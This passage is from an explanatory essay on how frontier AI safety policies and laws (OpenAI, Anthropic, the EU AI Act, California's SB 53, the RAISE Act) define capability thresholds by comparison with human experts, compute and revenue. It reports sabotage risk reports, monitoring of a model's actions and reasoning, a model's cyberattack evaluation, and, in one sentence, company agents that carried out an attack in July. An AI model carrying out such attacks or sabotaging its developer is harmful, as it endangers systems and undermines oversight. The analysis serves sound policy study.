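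The framework's sixth part produces no rating. It covers who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies that a system has passed, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rule. Aguilera Briones keeps these questions separate from the ratings because a person with money at stake can still be right. Huang gains if customers believe that Nvidia's chips produced AGI, which is a reason to ask for his evidence but doesn't show that he is wrong.

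The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft shows that who decides can change, so any answer should be dated. OpenAI at first decided alone, then needed a panel to confirm its decision, and six months later the companies removed most of what the decision affected. They could change the terms because both had signed the contract. A government that writes a foreign laboratory's definition into its own rules has no such power over later versions of the definition. Aguilera Briones wants governments to be able to examine imported definitions, dispute them and refuse changes, which would take expertise but would not require them to build their own AI.

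He admits that his framework has the weakness he uses it to find in others. He chose the definitions, rated them all himself and would benefit professionally if governments adopted his approach. Nobody has yet checked whether independent raters would agree with his table.

The ratings also rest on the assumption that a definition should produce a public verdict that opposing sides can accept. A contract that ends payments when AGI arrives needs that kind of definition. Someone deciding when to take precautions against dangerous AI may prefer a definition that sometimes gives a false alarm, because waiting until everyone agrees could leave too little time to act.

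## How do safety policies and laws use human comparisons?

AI companies have set thresholds in their own safety policies for abilities that could help cause a catastrophe. A model that reaches a threshold is supposed to get stronger safeguards. Many thresholds name a kind of person. Some of these depend on whether the AI could do that person's job. The rest depend on uplift, which is safety researchers' term for how much the AI would help such a person do something they couldn't do alone.

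Testing whether an AI can replace an expert requires different evidence from testing how much it helps a beginner. To find out whether an AI can replace a research engineer, testers give it an engineer's work and compare the results with an engineer's. To find out how much it helps a biology graduate, they need to compare what two groups of graduates achieve, one with the AI and one without. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, it might know more virology than most virologists but be little help to a beginner who can't describe what went wrong in her experiment.

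The table lists the comparisons to humans in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). "High" and "Critical" are OpenAI's two levels of danger.

| Threshold | Person or group named | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | Mid-career research engineer | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good assistant of this kind would |
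| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, Critical | Research scientist | Be a "superhuman" one, or make AI progress five times as fast |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Novice with a basic technical background | Help her create a known threat |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Expert | Enable the expert to develop a very dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat with no human help |
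| Anthropic, known weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Significantly help them make and use a weapon |
| Anthropic, new weapons | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | Significantly help it cause far more damage than COVID-19 did |
| Anthropic, automated research | Large, top-tier research teams | Fully automate their work or dramatically accelerate it |

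The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a similar threshold, which AI would reach if it could do, at roughly the same cost, all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI. None of the thresholds in the table has a limit on cost.

### The engineer and the intern

OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement combines the two kinds of comparison. The AI has to help the company's researchers as much as hiring an assistant for each of them would have in 2024, but it doesn't have to do the assistant's job itself. Like Greenblatt's January 2023 limit, the fixed year keeps the standard from rising.

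The Critical threshold has two alternative tests. The first is a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, but the threshold doesn't specify which scientists the AI must beat, or at what. The second test is much clearer. An improvement like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would have to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, and the company would have to keep up that pace for several months. This is a lagging indicator, so by the time a model met it, AI would already have been improving very fast for months. At the Critical level, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

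The choice of job title in OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement mattered in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, places Astra below that threshold. Days later, OpenAI announced that it had achieved its "automated research intern". The two claims are compatible because the threshold refers to a very good mid-career engineer, who is more useful than an intern. If the threshold had referred to an intern, OpenAI would have struggled to explain why its best model was below it.

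The evidence in the system card mostly concerns whether Astra can do particular parts of an engineer's work. In one test, it had to resolve 41 real problems from OpenAI's research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days. Astra resolved 32 of them (78%), which was below the score OpenAI had chosen as a sign of High capability. This result is useful evidence of debugging skill, but the threshold concerns how much the AI helps researchers overall.

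Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. If a day of agent work were worth about a third of a very good engineer's day, this would already equal one such assistant per researcher. But the figure measures effort rather than results. It is also an average, so a few teams using hundreds of agents could raise it without meeting the threshold, which requires help for every researcher. A direct test would compare researchers who have the AI with researchers who have human assistants and only the tools of 2024.

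### From an entry-level researcher to twice the pace

Anthropic used to have a threshold of the replacement kind. In March 2025 it split its thresholds for AI research into two levels: the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the ability to dramatically accelerate AI development. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the first level, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

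A model could outperform an entry-level researcher on most of the tasks people had thought to test and still be unable to do the researcher's whole job. Anthropic's own staff judged whether a model could do the whole job.

Because the comparison was vague, Anthropic decided not to rely on these assessments alone. It committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 even though it had judged that model to be below the threshold. In practice, Opus 4.5 had partly replaced the entry-level researcher as the reference point.

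The threshold in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect two weeks later, refers to top-tier teams rather than an entry-level researcher. Anthropic treats a model as having reached this threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that this means doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity.

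In Greenblatt's formula, faster researchers speed up only two-fifths of progress, so doubling their productivity would speed up overall progress by a factor of at most 2/5 × 2 + 3/5 = 1.4. To double overall progress, researchers would have to become at least 3.5 times as productive. A reader who took the first wording to be about productivity would therefore have expected Anthropic to act much earlier.

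The new threshold depends less on anyone's idea of a typical junior employee, but it is also hard to measure. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it historically had, which is close to the number in the policy. Someone would still have to determine how much of that speed came from the model rather than from extra staff and computing, and then express it relative to the pace of 2018 to 2024.

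Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because, if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may become less safe. The timing is also consistent with Anthropic having raised the standard because its models were about to reach it.

The rewrite also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, when a model reaches the automated-research threshold, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in a published safety roadmap. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments.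 The definition of the threshold therefore matters less than it did, at least for what Anthropic has committed to do alone.

### Helping a novice, measured against experts

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help, or "uplift", in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The most direct test would be to have novices do harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, with and without the model. OpenAI has used studies of this kind, but they are slow, and it also relies on four sets of written questions about laboratory work.

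On three of these tests, OpenAI compares the model with roughly the 80th percentile of a group of experts. On the test of tacit knowledge, which covers things people usually learn only by doing the work, it compares the model with the answers most experts gave.

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
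| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the threshold on three of the four tests. On the tacit knowledge test, that result depends on treating every refusal as a correct answer. This is a sensible precaution, since a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may know the answers, but it makes Astra's 90% score an upper limit. The human baselines are also small. Twelve experts took the test on unpublished protocols, so the 80th percentile depends mainly on the third- and fourth-best scores.

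The larger problem is that these tests compare the model with an expert, while the threshold is about a novice. An expert wrote each question and included the relevant details of the failed experiment. A novice would have to notice those details and carry out the model's advice herself. A model could therefore outscore most experts on these tests and still give her little help. It could also help her a lot despite scoring below most experts, because advice from even an average virologist is far better than none.

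As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High based on these tests, and says that further laboratory studies may change the conclusion. This seems right for a safety policy, because unnecessary safeguards are usually a much smaller mistake than missing ones. The same scores would be weak evidence for an advertisement claiming that Astra can turn a beginner into a virologist.

The tests for the Critical level instead use experts to help set thresholds. The model has to predict the results of real experiments, such as which variants of a virus shell will package successfully. OpenAI consulted outside experts about how high a score would be worrying, and surveyed 14 of them for three of the four current tests. Astra scored below the thresholds on all four. This method doesn't require comparing Astra's performance with a person's, but the result depends on whether the experts chose good thresholds,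 which OpenAI calls preliminary.

### When "help" became "replace"

Anthropic's threshold for new weapons has shifted from helping people develop them to something closer to replacing experts. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) covered AI that could significantly help threat actors such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Version 3.3 revised the threshold in May 2026. A model now has to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists through the whole process of developing such a weapon, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, an outside organisation that tracks company policies.

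Suppose a model could cut a capable team's work from five years to two, but only if the team's specialists checked its ideas and discarded the bad ones. This looks like significant help, so the model might well cross the earlier threshold, but it would not cross the later one because it could not replace the specialists.

ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic calls the change a clarification. On its policy page, Anthropic says the update "revises" the threshold to match the danger it has in mind more closely. The company may always have been thinking of teams that lack a top specialist, for whom help and replacement are nearly the same thing. But readers of the February text could not have known that, and the same model can meet the threshold under one wording but not the other. The policy has since changed again, and version 3.4 took effect in July.

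### A threshold with no person in it

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds don't name a group of people to compare models with. A model counts as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. Testers can check this directly by giving a model such a system and seeing whether it breaks in.

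OpenAI did this with Astra. Its experts supervised the model for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra broke into a widely used web browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it gained control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach Critical.

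No human baseline was necessary, and a comparison with the 90th-percentile hacker, for example, would have added little. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, saw it solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while the previous model solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a *fully* hardened target. Whether Astra had met the threshold still depended partly on what counts as "hardened" and how many systems count as "many".

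This threshold led OpenAI to encrypt stored versions of the model, monitor its actions and reasoning, and pause internal work that didn't meet the new rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the monitoring requires about 20% more computing and that OpenAI decided to rewrite the framework. The threshold wasn't the only cause of these changes, because OpenAI had already tightened its controls after its own agents carried out an attack in July.

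Seventeen months earlier, OpenAI had put o3 and o4-mini below High in all three categories. Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and still below High in self-improvement. OpenAI's security staff would have learned much less about what to protect against from a single label such as "expert-level". This supports the critics who want to name dangers directly.

### Why laws count computing and revenue

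Some of these company thresholds could become law. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says policies like his company's and Anthropic's may eventually need to become mandatory standards. OpenAI also argues that international standards "can create shared definitions of high-quality evidence", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Shared definitions would help, but OpenAI is expressing a hope about what standards could do. If a court had to decide what a "highly performant mid-career research engineer" is, each side's witnesses would probably give a different answer.

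Legislators have mostly avoided this problem by deciding who has to follow the rules based on numbers that companies already record. One of these is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Law | Training compute | Annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | More than 10²⁵ operations | No threshold |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million for the strictest duties |
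| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million |

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European threshold and below the American ones. A developer can do this calculation before training begins, without recruiting experts or waiting for test results.

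A training compute threshold is a poor measure of what a model can do. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, so a new developer could match it while staying far below the threshold in California or New York. A developer can also greatly improve a finished model without adding to its training compute, by giving it better tools or more time to think. The threshold can also cover mediocre models, because an inefficient company can use 10²⁶ operations to train one.

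Revenue has even less to do with a model's ability. It is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford auditors and paperwork, and using it spares small firms the heaviest duties. But a company with $400 million in revenue and a very dangerous model would escape some of the rules that apply to a company with $600 million in revenue and a harmless model.

The EU's law partly corrects for this. Its legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. A model above the compute threshold is only presumed to have these capabilities. Its developer can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. Regulators therefore need to know what the best models can do, but they don't need a human baseline. The standard rises whenever the best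 models improve.

California's law uses compute and revenue to determine which developers it covers, but it also uses a human comparison. The catastrophic risks those developers have to consider include a model giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The phrase doesn't specify whether the expert is a competent laboratory scientist or one of the world's leading specialists, the difference that mattered in Anthropic's revision.

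Laws and company policies also differ in the harm they cover. Under California law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's framework addresses risks of death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic gives no number. It says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and handles legal definitions such as California's in separate documents. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the law but not under its developer's policy.

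### "Super intelligence" as an official name

In September 2026 the US government began using "super intelligence" in official names. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, it announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The US said both sides had agreed to the term. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), though Beijing also said it valued Washington's use of the term.

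A few days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026).

Neither name sets a capability threshold, and the accord's reported terms don't need one because they concern how companies are run. The accord is about systems far beyond any the companies sell if "super intelligence" has Bostrom's meaning, or about their current products if it is a grander name for advanced AI, as China's wording suggests. The two governments can use different names for the same meetings as long as neither has to decide whether a particular system qualifies.

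The grander name may make officials take the risks more seriously, or it may make them treat the subject as a race for a prize. Both claims are only arguments so far, since an "Accord on Artificial Intelligence" could have had the same terms. The effect of a definition is much easier to document when money or permission depends on it, as payments did under OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", so the scope of the ban would depend on a comparison with humans.

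This is much more specific than the American names because it gives a reference group, a set of domains and a strict combination rule. It doesn't specify how much better "significantly" means, what the AI may cost, or who would test it. These gaps are normal in a short public statement meant to win support for a principle, but a legislator would have to fill them.

She would also have to deal with timing, because the ban is on development. A company would already have broken the law by the time it proved its system was superintelligent, so regulators would need an earlier sign, such as the compute in a planned training run or the automation of AI research. Their enforcement would then have the weaknesses of whichever sign they chose. The words "essentially all" would also leave out a system that could break into most of the world's computers but was worse than people at teaching or managing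 a project.
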